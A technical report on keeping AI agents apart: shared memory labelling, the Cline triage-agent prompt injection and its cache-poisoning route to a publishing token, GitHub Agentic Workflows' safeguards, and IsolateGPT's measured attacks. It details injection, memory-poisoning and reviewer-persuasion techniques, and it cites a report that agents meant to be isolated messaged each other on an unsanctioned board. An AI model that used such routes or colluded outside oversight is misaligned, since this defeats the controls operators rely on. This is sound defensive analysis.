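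Everyone had access to everything in that test, so the 61% doesn't measure the reduction under restricted permissions. Calls also fell in the simulated company, where permissions differed, but its open-ended questions had no correct answers to measure accuracy against.

In a third test, five users asked five agents the same 100 science questions at nine stages, while the number of permitted user-agent pairs rose from 5 to 25 and then fell back to 5.

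| Stage | Permitted pairs | Accuracy | Resource calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 of 25 | 27% | 0.46 |
| Fifth | 25 of 25 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ninth | 5 of 25 | 37% | 0.06 |

Accuracy depended heavily on permissions. Resource calls had almost disappeared by the end because the agents could reuse stored answers, but the same questions were repeated, which made memory unusually likely to help. Rezazadeh and colleagues show, as evidence of privacy, that users reached only the agents and resources they had permission for at each stage. This is a weaker test than having somebody try to extract withdrawn information from the answers. The researchers also acknowledge that the models in their system may occasionally breach a policy.

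*GateMem* (2026) tests shared memory more directly, with 91 long episodes in which several people use one agent. It found a consistent tension between giving useful answers, respecting access limits and forgetting what people ask the agent to delete. *AIM* (2026) automatically classifies memories as private or shared and enforces access in the search index, before the model receives anything. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) warns that low leakage in its tests doesn't justify deploying shared memory without access control.

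### Four arrangements for two agents

According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current frameworks either share all memory between agents or give each agent a store that no other agent can read. The help desk could also use two arrangements between these extremes. The table shows how each arrangement handles secrets moving down to the assistant and strangers' text moving up to the operations agent.

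| Arrangement | Secrets moving down | Strangers' text moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Blocked | Blocked |
| One store with namespaces | Blocked if the assistant can't read the operations agent's namespace | Blocked if the operations agent reads only its own namespace and the assistant can't write there |
| One store filtered by label | Blocked if every secret has the right label | Blocked only if the labels also record trust |
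| One-way sharing upward after checks | Blocked | Limited to what the checks let through |

Separate stores are the easiest to verify, but they prevent the operations agent from learning from the assistant's notes that twelve customers have reported the same fault. Giving each agent its own store also doesn't stop MINJA, where the attacker and victim use the same agent, so the company would have to divide memory by user as well. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could still hijack somebody's account, but that is much harder than asking the agent questions.

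Separate memory stores also keep agents isolated only if the agents have nowhere else to leave messages. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Namespaces give the same separation if the permissions are right, but a wildcard like the one in AgentCore's default roles removes it. Products differ in how much deliberate setup sharing requires. In Letta's *Shared memory*, each agent has its own memory, and somebody must attach the organisation's shared repository to each agent that needs it. Agno's *Share Memory between Agents* describes how agents with the same database table and user ID can read each other's memories of that user. A developer who copies one agent's settings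 to another could therefore share memory by accident.

Labels are more flexible because two agents can share one note without sharing a whole folder, but they require a correct decision about every note. Collaborative Memory uses labels, but only for the first of the two directions.

One-way sharing suits the help desk best. The assistant submits notes, and the operations agent reads them but sends nothing back. This satisfies Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules but makes an exception to Biba's integrity rules, so its safety depends on how the notes are checked. An ordinary program can check a count of affected customers or a fault category chosen from a fixed list. A model would have to judge free text, and the trust scores show that such judgments can be badly wrong.

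### Which label a mixed summary should carry

Suppose the operations agent investigates a slow payroll page. It reads a customer's ticket, the company's public status page, and a configuration file that contains a database password. The memory software then summarises the session in one note that includes the complaint, the maintenance times from the status page, and the password.

Most of the note is public, but a public label would let the assistant read the password. The safe rule gives a summary the highest secrecy of any of its sources and the lowest trust. With 1 for secret or trusted and 0 for public or untrusted, the labels are:

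| Text | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's ticket | 0 | 0 |
| Public status page | 0 | 1 |
| Configuration file | 1 | 1 |
| Summary of all three | max(0, 0, 1) = 1 | min(0, 1, 1) = 0 |

The summary is too secret for the assistant to read and too untrusted for the operations agent to act on. Both parts of the label are correct, but together they make the summary nearly useless. Later summaries that draw on it inherit its restrictions. Relaxing the trust part of the label would allow what Habler calls trust laundering, in which untrusted data mixes with trusted data until it passes for normal context.

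Writing separate summaries from separate inputs is safer than having a model remove the password from the note and then labelling the rest public. A program can confirm that the exact password is gone, but not that the note no longer reveals which server has a weak configuration. A summary of the ticket and the status page has secrecy 0 and trust 0, so the assistant can read it. A summary of the status page and the configuration file has secrecy 1 and trust 1, so the operations agent can rely on it.

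This works only if a fresh session writes each summary. A model's output can depend on anything in its input, so the label has to cover everything the session contained, including sources that the summary doesn't mention. Software outside the model has to apply the label, as in the research design SEAgent.

Collaborative Memory follows the same principle for secrecy. Each fragment lists all the resources it came from, so an agent that lacks permission for any one of them cannot read even a redacted version. *MAP-Graph* (2026) adds an optional trust label to each entry and records which earlier entries it came from. If the company discovers that a ticket was malicious, it can use those links to find every summary derived from that ticket.

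### AWS's guidance on memory

AWS's *Secure agent memory and state*, part of its Agentic AI Lens, sets out five levels of maturity for agent memory:

| Level | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Agents, users or sessions share memory, and nothing checks what they write |
| 2. Emerging | Each session or user has its own partition, with basic format checks and central logs |
| 3. Defined | Namespaces divide data automatically, and filters check the content of entries |
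| 4. Proactive | The same checks cover every write path, and software verifies a signature on every read |
| 5. Optimized | Simulated attacks test the memory regularly, and detection triggers automatic containment |

AWS warns against checking only what arrives through the public interface. Content can also reach memory through tool outputs, messages from other agents and the step that condenses conversations into long-term notes. For example, a check on the chat window would miss a ticket that the assistant fetches with a tool. AWS lists checking every write path under level 4, so a company at level 3 may still have this gap.

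The signatures at level 4 show whether somebody has altered an entry since the software saved it. They wouldn't detect MINJA, because in that attack the agent's own software saves the false record and would sign it like any other. AWS also recommends keeping every version of each entry, which would help investigators find out when a false record entered the store.

False memories can arise without an attacker. If a model invents a fact and the software saves it, agents may treat it as established in later sessions and build on it. For important outputs, AWS recommends checking that the source material supports a statement before the software saves it as a long-term memory.

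## Cline, where a triage agent and a release job shared a cache

A shared store can connect two automated jobs even if nobody set it up as an agent's memory. In February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, using a token exposed by a weakness in Cline's build system. The weakness began with an agent that answered public bug reports. It had no access to the token, but it shared a cache with a job that did.

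### Workflows, tokens and caches

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub and automate routine work with its Actions service. An Actions workflow is a list of steps that GitHub runs on a temporary machine in response to an event, such as a new bug report, or at a set time. A workflow that releases software needs a publication token, a credential for uploading new versions to a registry. Cline publishes its command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and its extension for the VS Code editor on two other registries, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

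Most programs depend on many outside packages, and downloading them for every run is slow, so a workflow can save them in a build cache for later runs to restore. GitHub's *cache action usage* explains that workflows in the same repository and branch can share a cache, whose contents are "not signed or verified". The restored files can include programs that the workflow then runs.

### How a read-only agent could reach the release job

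On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that ran Anthropic's Claude Code on each new issue, GitHub's term for a public report or request. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) writes that the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the weakness, adds in *Clinejection* that the only secret directly exposed to the workflow was a key for Anthropic's models.

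Those are reasonable permissions for a triage agent, but Cline had also let it run commands. Rizwan writes that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Khan tested the prompt injection on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

The triage workflow and the nightly release workflow, which publishes a test version, both ran on the repository's default branch. At the time, GitHub let any workflow on that branch write to the shared cache, even one with no caching steps. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could therefore put altered packages in the cache. The nightly job would restore them and run the attacker's code with access to its publication tokens.

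The triage job and the release job ran on separate machines with separate credentials, and the triage machine could be gone before the release job started. The cache connected them because the triage job could write to it, and the release job ran the files it found there without checking who had saved them. A false entry in an agent's memory can connect two jobs in a similar way, but a model has to follow it. Here an ordinary program ran the files, so a more careful model in the release job would not have helped.

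The agent's "read-only" access applied to the source code. GitHub automatically granted write access to the cache, so someone reviewing the workflow's listed permissions would not have seen it. Isolation had failed by the earlier definition, because an attacker who took over the agent could obtain the publication tokens.

### From the report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline before he published his findings.

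| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the weakness through GitHub and by e-mail |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release runs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and within 30 minutes Cline removes the triage workflow and begins replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen npm and OpenVSX credentials still work, and Khan forwards the claim to Cline |
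| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, and minutes later marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

The unauthorised version was live for about eight hours. It contained the same program as the previous release, with one added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline audited its releases back to 21 December and found no other unauthorised ones. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low.

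### What Cline confirms and what outsiders infer

Cline confirms that the weakness existed, that it exposed the npm token, and that somebody used the token on 17 February. Rizwan says only that an attacker could have used the route through the cache. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, but The Hacker News (2026) presents the cache route as "exactly what happened".

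The evidence for a cache attack is fairly strong. The failed nightly runs showed a rare pattern that Khan associates with a cache-poisoning tool he had released, and the anonymous message arrived a week before the unauthorised release. The evidence that the attacker got in through the triage agent is weaker. Khan calls the agent the most obvious path but says it's unclear whether the attacker used it, and Rizwan cites no triage run that wrote to the cache.

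The usual figure of about 4,000 downloads also comes from outside Cline. It appears in Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, published by the security company StepSecurity, while Cline's post-mortem gives no count. A rough check is possible with the 418,545 downloads of the whole package over 30 days that Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, reports for the security company Endor Labs:

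418,545 ÷ 30 × (8 ÷ 24) ≈ 4,650

The figure of 4,000 is therefore plausible, but it isn't a count of people, since automated builds download packages too.

The two companies disagree about how dangerous the attack was. Likhith warns that OpenClaw installs a background service that survives restarts and could give an attacker lasting access. Plate found that this release neither installed nor started the service, and thinks the attack was more like a prank. Plate's finding is more relevant because Likhith describes what OpenClaw does once somebody has set it up.

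### Nightly tokens with production powers

Cline had protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. The production workflow didn't restore anything from the cache, and Cline told Khan that the workflow required a maintainer's approval. But somebody with a nightly token could bypass both protections, because the registries accepted that token for production releases too.

Khan explains that the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published the nightly and production versions of its extension under one identity. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions of its command-line tool. Separate tokens for the nightly workflow could therefore still have been used to publish production releases, just as separate roles with the same wildcard didn't separate agents in AgentCore.

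The possible damage was much greater than the actual damage. The extension had more than five million installs, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). A malicious update would have reached everyone who had automatic updates on and run with access to their source code and keys.

Khan recommends publishing nightly versions under a different package name, with a token that works only for that package, and using a separate publisher identity for the nightly extension. Someone who stole the nightly credentials could then have attacked nightly testers but not other users. Existing testers would have to switch to the new package, which is a minor inconvenience. Rizwan doesn't list this separation among Cline's changes.

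### The token that stayed active

Removing the triage workflow on 9 February did not revoke tokens an attacker had already copied. Cline had to do that separately, and it deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token was still active but didn't appear there.

A safer check is to try the old token and confirm that the registry refuses it. Cline now requires staff to verify the credential itself rather than rely on a dashboard. The anonymous warning had given Cline a reason to make this check a week before the attack, and Cline later admitted to Khan that it should have investigated more carefully.

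The post-mortem may also overstate how well Cline handled the other tokens. Rizwan writes that Cline properly replaced the OpenVSX token on 9 February, but the anonymous sender claimed a day later that the old one still worked. Snyk lists a second round of replacements on 11 February. If the sender was telling the truth, the extension was exposed for longer than Rizwan's account suggests.

An expiry date can limit the damage from a failed revocation. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that new npm publishing tokens of this type would expire after seven days by default, and after 90 at most. A seven-day token created by 9 February would have expired by 16 February, the day before the attack. But somebody would have to give the nightly job a new token every week, and would be strongly tempted to choose the 90-day maximum instead.

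### Why the JetBrains plugin was never exposed

Cline also makes a plugin for JetBrains code editors. Its code is in a separate repository with its own publishing credentials, and Rizwan reports that the weakness never exposed them. The triage agent could not have written to that repository's cache, and the stolen tokens could not be used to publish the plugin.

The VS Code extension also had no unauthorised release, but for a different reason. The attacker could reach its tokens, so it was safe only because Cline replaced them before anybody used them, or because the attacker chose not to use them. The plugin's safety didn't depend on how quickly Cline responded or on what the attacker wanted. This shows that the damage from this weakness stopped at the repository boundary. It doesn't show how well the plugin's own build system would resist an attack, because nobody is known to have attacked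 it.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports open-source JavaScript projects, similarly recommends a dedicated release repository with very limited access. This means maintaining two repositories and moving code between them. The separation protects the release only if the release repository doesn't automatically run files prepared in the less trusted one.

### Which of Cline's changes restore separation

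Cline removed the triage agent, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publication credentials, and moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials. Only the cache change separates the release job from weaker jobs. It works even if an attacker takes over another workflow by a method unrelated to AI. It also makes builds slower, by a few minutes according to Khan.

Removing the agent ended automatic replies to issues and blocked only one route to the cache. Any other workflow that ran an outsider's code could still have reached it. Cline says any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands, which is a better long-term answer. GitHub Agentic Workflows goes further by keeping secrets and write access from the agent and having a separate job make the changes.

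The new npm credentials mainly reduce the damage. In trusted publishing, a workflow proves its identity through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a sign-in standard, and npm gives it a short-lived token in return. There is no permanent token to steal in January and use in February, or to miss when replacing credentials. The package's owner also has to block publishing with ordinary tokens. Plate infers from npm's records that Cline had trusted publishing before the attack but still allowed ordinary tokens, so the thief could bypass it. Trusted publishing did help with detection. StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because it came from a user account and lacked the usual proof of where it was built.

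Trusted publishing can't protect a release job that is already running an attacker's code. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records that the attacker poisoned a shared cache through a proposed code change, then took the workflow's OIDC token from the machine's memory. InfoQ (2026) reports that the attacker never stole an npm token, because the release workflow could obtain publishing credentials by itself. GitHub's announcement of the feature, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), went too far in saying that these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

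The *Security Model* of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, recommends building the software in one job and publishing it in another that does nothing else. Malicious code in the build then can't steal the publishing credential, but it can still alter the files that the second job publishes. So the build job also has to avoid caches that less trusted jobs can write to.

Another safeguard is a setting, described in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), that lets a workflow submit a version but not release it until a maintainer approves. An unplanned version that appears at 3:26 in the morning should be easy to reject, but a bad nightly version would be easier to miss because one arrives every day. A package can now have several trusted publishing configurations, but GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) warns that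 they "never restrict one another". If the nightly configuration allows direct publishing, strict settings on the production configuration won't protect the package.

In June 2026, GitHub also stopped workflows that outsiders can start from writing to the default branch's cache, though they can still read it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This change would have blocked the route from Cline's triage agent, which ran whenever somebody opened an issue.

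The rule depends on what starts a workflow, not on what it reads, so scheduled workflows can still write to the cache even when they read text from strangers. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines a published example in which a scheduled workflow collects public issues and puts them into a model's prompt. If an agent in such a workflow can run commands, a stranger's issue could still lead it to poison the cache. The default permissions in Now Assist had the same gap.

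## GitHub Agentic Workflows, where the agent proposes and a separate job writes

Cline ran its triage agent as an ordinary step in a GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub designed its own system for running coding agents in Actions, GitHub Agentic Workflows, on the assumption that a stranger may take control of the agent. A developer describes a task, such as sorting new bug reports, in plain English and lists the kinds of change the agent may propose. A compiler turns both into an Actions workflow with several jobs. The agent's job can read the repository but can't change anything on GitHub. It produces a list of proposed changes, and a separate job makes the ones that pass a series of checks.

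### One trust domain, divided into layers

GitHub's *Under the hood* starts from the premise that everything in an ordinary Actions job shares one trust domain, so any program can reach what the others can. Keys and tokens are in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read. This is convenient for fixed scripts, which do the same thing every time. But a stranger who steers an agent that has command-line access can make it search those files and post what it finds in a public comment.

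The design has three layers. The substrate layer consists of the virtual machine, its containers and the network between them. The configuration layer determines which containers run, how they connect, and which tokens each one gets. The planning layer splits the work into stages and specifies what each stage may pass to the next. The table gives an example of a failure in each layer, based on the account of failures in GitHub's *Security Architecture*.

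| Layer | Example of a failure | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The author allows too many kinds of change | The agent stays in its container and has only the tokens the configuration gave it |
| Configuration | The author gives the agent's container a token that can write | The containers stay separate, but the agent can bypass the planned checks |
| Substrate | The agent breaks out of its container | Little on that machine, though the credentials for writing belong to a later job |

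Each layer limits the damage from failures in the layers above it but can't make up for failures in the layers below. A careful plan doesn't help if the agent already has a token that can write. GitHub warns that the higher layers' guarantees may not hold if the substrate layer fails. An attacker who escaped the container could reach other containers' keys on the same machine, and would lack the write credentials only because the job that uses them hasn't started yet.

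### One bug report from start to finish

Suppose the company with the help desk publishes its software on GitHub, and a stranger opens an issue about a crash. The company's workflow lets the agent post one comment on the issue and create up to three new issues, in case a report describes several faults.

Before the agent starts, one job checks the role of the person who triggered the workflow, so the company has to allow strangers to trigger this one. Another job cleans the issue's text. It disables mentions of other users, turns HTML tags into plain text, and removes links to domains that aren't on an approved list, but it doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary English.

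The agent then runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. In public repositories, a filter outside the model normally hides content from the agent unless it was written by the repository's owners, members or collaborators. A company that wants its agent to read strangers' issues has to loosen this filter, so it is more useful for an agent that updates documentation than for one that triages bug reports.

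A firewall limits the agent's network access to approved domains. The agent also normally needs keys to call a language model and use tools. GitHub keeps the model's key in a separate container, the API proxy, which the agent sends its requests through. Another container, the MCP gateway, holds the credentials for the tools. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore use the model and the tools but can't copy the keys. GitHub warns against relying on the API proxy to authenticate code inside the agent's container. A malicious program there could presumably use the model at the company's expense.

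GitHub wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets". GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) relaxes this slightly by allowing the agent a read-only token. Coding agents also need compilers and other programs from the host machine, so GitHub compromises again by giving the agent read-only access to the machine's file system and covering selected folders with empty ones. The covered folders amount to a list of prohibitions, which Saltzer and Schroeder advised against, and the agent could read a secret in any folder missing from the list.

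To post its comment, the agent calls a tool that checks the format of the request, saves the request to a file and reports success. Nothing appears on GitHub yet. If the comment refers to a new issue that hasn't been created yet, the agent can't know the issue's number, so it uses a temporary name and the write job fills in the real number later.

After the agent exits, software searches its files for known secrets and masks them. A detection job then has a model look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If the detection job approves, the write job starts, with only the permissions it needs for the listed kinds of change. It handles requests in a fixed order:

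1. Check the format.
2. Compare the number of requests of each kind with the limit.
3. Clean the text, for example by disabling mentions of people who aren't on a list.
4. Remove links to unapproved domains, if the author has listed approved ones.
5. Check that the workflow may write to the target repository.
6. Replace temporary names with real numbers.
7. Make the change on GitHub.

A request that fails any of the first six steps never reaches the seventh. By default, the comment ends with a link to the run that produced it, so a maintainer can trace it. The write job is an ordinary program with the same role as OpenSSH's monitor. The help desk needed a program like this between its two agents.

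### Fifty issues and a code change

Suppose the stranger's report also tells the agent to open fifty issues and change the software's login code, and the agent does everything it can to comply.

| Attempted action | What applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create 50 issues | The limit of three per run | The write job rejects all 50 |
| Put the new code directly into the repository | The agent's read-only access | GitHub refuses |
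| Propose the new code for review | The author hasn't enabled this kind of change | The agent has no tool for it |
| Comment on a different issue | Comments may go only to the issue that started the run | No comment appears there |

The agent can still edit the login code in its own copy of the repository, but that copy disappears with the temporary machine.

The write job rejects all fifty issues, not just the last 47, because GitHub wants to avoid leaving a task half done. This lets the stranger block honest work, since any legitimate new issue from the same run is lost too. He could also ask for only three issues and get them. The limit applies to each run separately, so if he opens fifty reports and each starts a run, the agent could create

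50 × 3 = 150

new issues. With GitHub's default limit of one issue per run, it could still create 50. There is also a surprising default for authors who leave out the list of permitted changes. They might expect an agent that can't change anything, but the compiler adds permission to create one issue per run.

If the author enables pull requests, GitHub's term for proposed code changes, the new login code would arrive as a draft by default, and a maintainer would see the exact change before approving it. Itdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported during the technical preview that an agent's pull requests never merge automatically. But by October 2026 the specification listed an operation for merging pull requests and an auto-merge setting, so human review of code now depends on how each company sets up its workflows.

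### Memory that later runs read

Agents can also keep notes between runs in a folder that the workflow saves in the Actions cache. A cache like this connected Cline's triage agent to its release job. A run that reads strangers' text could leave a false note in the notes folder for a trusted run. The "Cache Memory Integrity" section of GitHub's specification sets out rules to prevent this.

Each run gets one of four levels, based on a policy for the GitHub content it may read. The highest level, `merged`, is for content that has been reviewed and merged into the main code. Below it are `approved`, `unapproved` and `none`, which is for workflows without a policy. Each saved cache's name includes the level and a short code computed from the policy, so a cache saved under one policy doesn't match the name for another.

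Inside the folder, Git keeps a separate branch of notes for each level. Before the agent starts, the software selects the branch for the run's level and copies in the notes from higher levels. If two notes conflict, the software keeps the higher level's version.

| Level of the run | Notes it can read | Runs that can read its notes |
|---|---|---|
| `merged` | `merged` only | All four levels |
| `approved` | `merged`, `approved` | `approved`, `unapproved`, `none` |
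| `unapproved` | `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved` | `unapproved`, `none` |
| `none` | All four levels | `none` only |

If these rules work as intended, a run that reads untrusted text can't write anything that a more trusted run will read. This is Biba's strict integrity policy. (The specification names the Bell–LaPadula rules instead, but those protect secrecy.)

The policy has the same gaps as Biba's. It doesn't protect secrets, because a run at `none` can read trusted runs' notes, including anything private in them. It also doesn't separate users at the same level, so one stranger's report could lead the agent to save a note that affects how it handles another stranger's report, as in MINJA. Because the level depends on a policy for GitHub content, reading a malicious web page on an approved domain doesn't appear to lower the level.

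Provisions for older caches weaken the protection between levels. If a run finds no cache for its own level and policy, it falls back to any cache whose name begins with `memory-`, a prefix all levels share. A trusted run could therefore restore a folder that an untrusted run saved. It would still select the trusted branch in that folder, but GitHub acknowledges that a compromised machine could alter Git's stored data directly.

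The specification requires a future major version to remove this fallback. That may create a different problem, because without the fallback each level would restore only its own caches, and trusted notes would have no obvious way to reach the lower levels.

The other provision covers folders created before the levels existed. The software imports their files at `merged`, the highest level, even though nobody recorded where the files came from. A false note from a stranger's old report could then reach every later run. GitHub says it changed the cache names because old data has no provenance and using it blindly would give no security guarantee. Importing the old files at `none` would be more consistent with that reasoning. A company can avoid the problem by deleting its old caches before it upgrades.

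GitHub's June 2026 restriction on caches should cover these notes too, with the same gap for scheduled workflows.

### What a permitted comment can carry

In the example, a stranger who controls the agent can get one comment and three issues posted per run, with almost any text. This still counts as strict isolation, so the company has to consider what effects the text could have.

The comment could recommend a malicious download in the company's name. According to GitHub's specification, the link filter works only if the author has listed approved domains, and the list is empty by default. Even a list containing only `github.com` would allow a link to the stranger's repository. GitHub accepts that an agent may still write plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

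A comment could also leak confidential text. The masking step looks for exact copies of known secrets, so it would miss a secret that the agent had rewritten in another form. This makes it more important to keep secrets away from the agent. In a private repository, the code and issues are also confidential, but the agent has to read them. A default policy restricts workflows in such repositories from sending data to public places, and the compiler's strict mode, which is on by default, rejects attempts to opt out.

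The detection job is a weaker safeguard because it normally uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions. It reads the agent's output, which may include the stranger's words, so the stranger can try to persuade this model too. He et al. found that a reviewing model could recognise a dangerous action and still allow it. A mistake does less harm here than in a system that relies on the reviewer alone, because the detection job has no write access and the write job still applies its own limits. Companies can also add ordinary security scanners at this stage.

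A false alarm normally blocks every proposed change, including legitimate ones. The specification describes a warning mode, in which some outputs, such as code reviews, go ahead with a warning attached. This avoids losing useful work, but a person has to read the warning and act on it.

### Approved steps that add up to a leak

In July 2026, Novee Security reported weaknesses in the coding-agent pipelines of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, had tested each company's own repository. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes what he found.

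In Anthropic's pipeline, an agent read a bug report in a pull request and proposed commands based on it. The software approved the commands because they looked safe, then by default published their output on the same public page. Each decision seemed reasonable alone, but together they revealed secrets. Anthropic fixed each specific weakness, but Meged kept finding others. He says the last attack used no outside connection and left no logs, so a firewall or a log review would probably have missed it.

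The problem in OpenAI's Codex affected workflows with several stages that share a workspace, the folder where the agent works. A later stage trusted files an earlier one had left there. Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set, and the resulting advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. Novee builds automated attack-testing agents and so benefits from attention to such problems, but Anthropic's bounties and Google's advisory support its findings.

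Meged recommends that each stage recheck whether it can trust what it receives instead of relying on an earlier decision. GitHub's write job does this for proposed changes. GitHub's agent also has fewer secrets it could reveal than an agent in the same trust domain as every key in the job. But Meged tested other companies' pipelines, so his results don't show whether GitHub's would have resisted the same attacks.

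According to GitHub's specification, the agent shares a workspace with the server that records its proposals. The agent can write to this workspace, and the server later runs Git commands there with a GitHub token. An agent could leave misleading files to make the server use the wrong folder. To limit this risk, the server first consults a list of folders that the compiler prepared in advance, and it checks the target repository before sending any code.

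This token seems to conflict with a diagram in the same specification, which shows that server without access to GitHub's API. A company reviewing the system should find out what the token permits, since it's the most obvious exception to the separation between the agent and the write job. Researchers have shown that coding agents sharing a workspace can alter each other's settings.

### Release status and cost

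During the technical preview, GitHub told developers to use the system at their own risk, according to Itdaily. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview in June. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the full release followed on 28 October and covers GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans. The specification was still a working draft that month.

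Not every workflow has the full separation. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A developer who adds a job that runs files from the agent's workspace with a publication token recreates the problem GitHub set out to solve. GitHub's strict mode rejects direct write permissions when it compiles a workflow, so custom jobs may be the easier mistake to make.

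The system also costs money to run. During the technical preview, GitHub typically charged two premium requests, its billing unit for some AI use, for each run with the default settings of Copilot, its coding assistant, according to Itdaily. That would fit with the agent and the detection job each using a model. A summary in GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* warns that workflows that run on every pull request "can quietly accumulate large API bills" and says GitHub found inefficiencies in its own workflows.

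The specification excludes performance benchmarks from its scope. It rates many of the defences as highly effective, but these ratings are GitHub's own judgements, without attack success rates to support them. It recommends security tests with malicious instructions, attempts to exceed the limits, and attempts to reach other repositories. A company could run the same tests on its own workflows, including any custom jobs, before letting issues from strangers trigger them.

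## IsolateGPT and SEAgent, two research designs that enforce separation outside the model

IsolateGPT and SEAgent are research designs that enforce separation outside the model. Unlike GitHub's system, both have measured attack success rates. IsolateGPT puts each application in its own compartment and limits what passes between compartments. SEAgent lets agents communicate, but it tracks where their information came from and blocks some actions based on untrusted sources.

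### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

IsolateGPT is a design for chat assistants that use apps from outside developers. Such an app consists mostly of a description in ordinary English and an address for requests. In a typical assistant, one model reads the descriptions of all the apps, so one app can influence how the model uses another. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) tested this with two ride-hailing apps they had written. When the user asked for the cheaper ride, the model without isolation followed one app's instruction to add $10 to the other's fare.

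IsolateGPT runs each app in a "spoke", a separate process with its own model instance and memory. The operating system restricts what the process can do, and the app can contact only its own internet domain. A central "hub" receives the user's requests, uses a model to plan which apps to run, and keeps a memory of the user's conversations with all of them. In the ride-hailing test, the planted instruction affected only its own app's spoke, and a spoke without an app compared the fares.

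Spokes can't contact each other directly. The hub and every spoke have an operator, an ordinary program that passes messages in fixed formats. Suppose a user asks the assistant to e-mail a colleague the annual report from her cloud drive:

1. The hub's planning model chooses the e-mail app, with the drive app to help it, and the hub starts the e-mail spoke.
2. The e-mail spoke's model works out that it needs a file, and its operator asks the hub for that function. The spoke doesn't learn which apps the user has installed.
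3. The hub replies with the format for a request, the format of the response to expect, and a temporary identifier for the drive app's spoke.
4. The e-mail spoke fills in the request. The user approves it, and the hub passes it to the drive spoke.
5. The drive spoke's operator checks the format, and its model fetches the file. The user approves the response, and the hub returns it.
6. The user gives a final approval before the e-mail app sends the message, because nobody can undo that step.

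An operator can check a date or a number without help, but a person has to judge free text. Wu and colleagues also tested a malicious e-mail that told the model to send out private documents from the drive and delete the evidence. The attack worked without isolation, but in IsolateGPT the e-mail spoke couldn't reach the drive without the user's consent.

### How much depends on the user

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. The attacks tried to misuse apps, steal data from them, or steal data from the assistant's own memory. They succeeded 20.2% of the time without isolation. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks (about 121) reached a permission request, and each request carried a warning.

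The study involved no users, and it counts these attacks as blocked because it assumes that users would refuse any request with a warning. If users approved every such request, up to 7.6% of the attacks could succeed, still less than 20.2%.

The warnings come from comparing each request with the plan the hub makes before any app runs. This makes them harder to manipulate than a judgement made after the model has read the malicious text. But except for irreversible actions, users can grant permission for a whole session or permanently, and may then never see a later warning. *AgentGuard* (2026), which describes a research framework with the same name as AppOmni's product, says that IsolateGPT starts a human review only when the model requests one. A company therefore can't set its own conditions for a review.

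IsolateGPT also isn't designed to stop attacks within a single app, so a malicious message can still influence how the e-mail app uses the rest of the mailbox.

### What the compartments cost

On requests that needed apps, IsolateGPT and the version without isolation both gave correct answers 95% of the time when apps had to exchange data and 100% of the time otherwise. The tasks were simple, though. One set used 26 apps that each typed a single letter.

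| Type of request | Number | Without isolation | IsolateGPT | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

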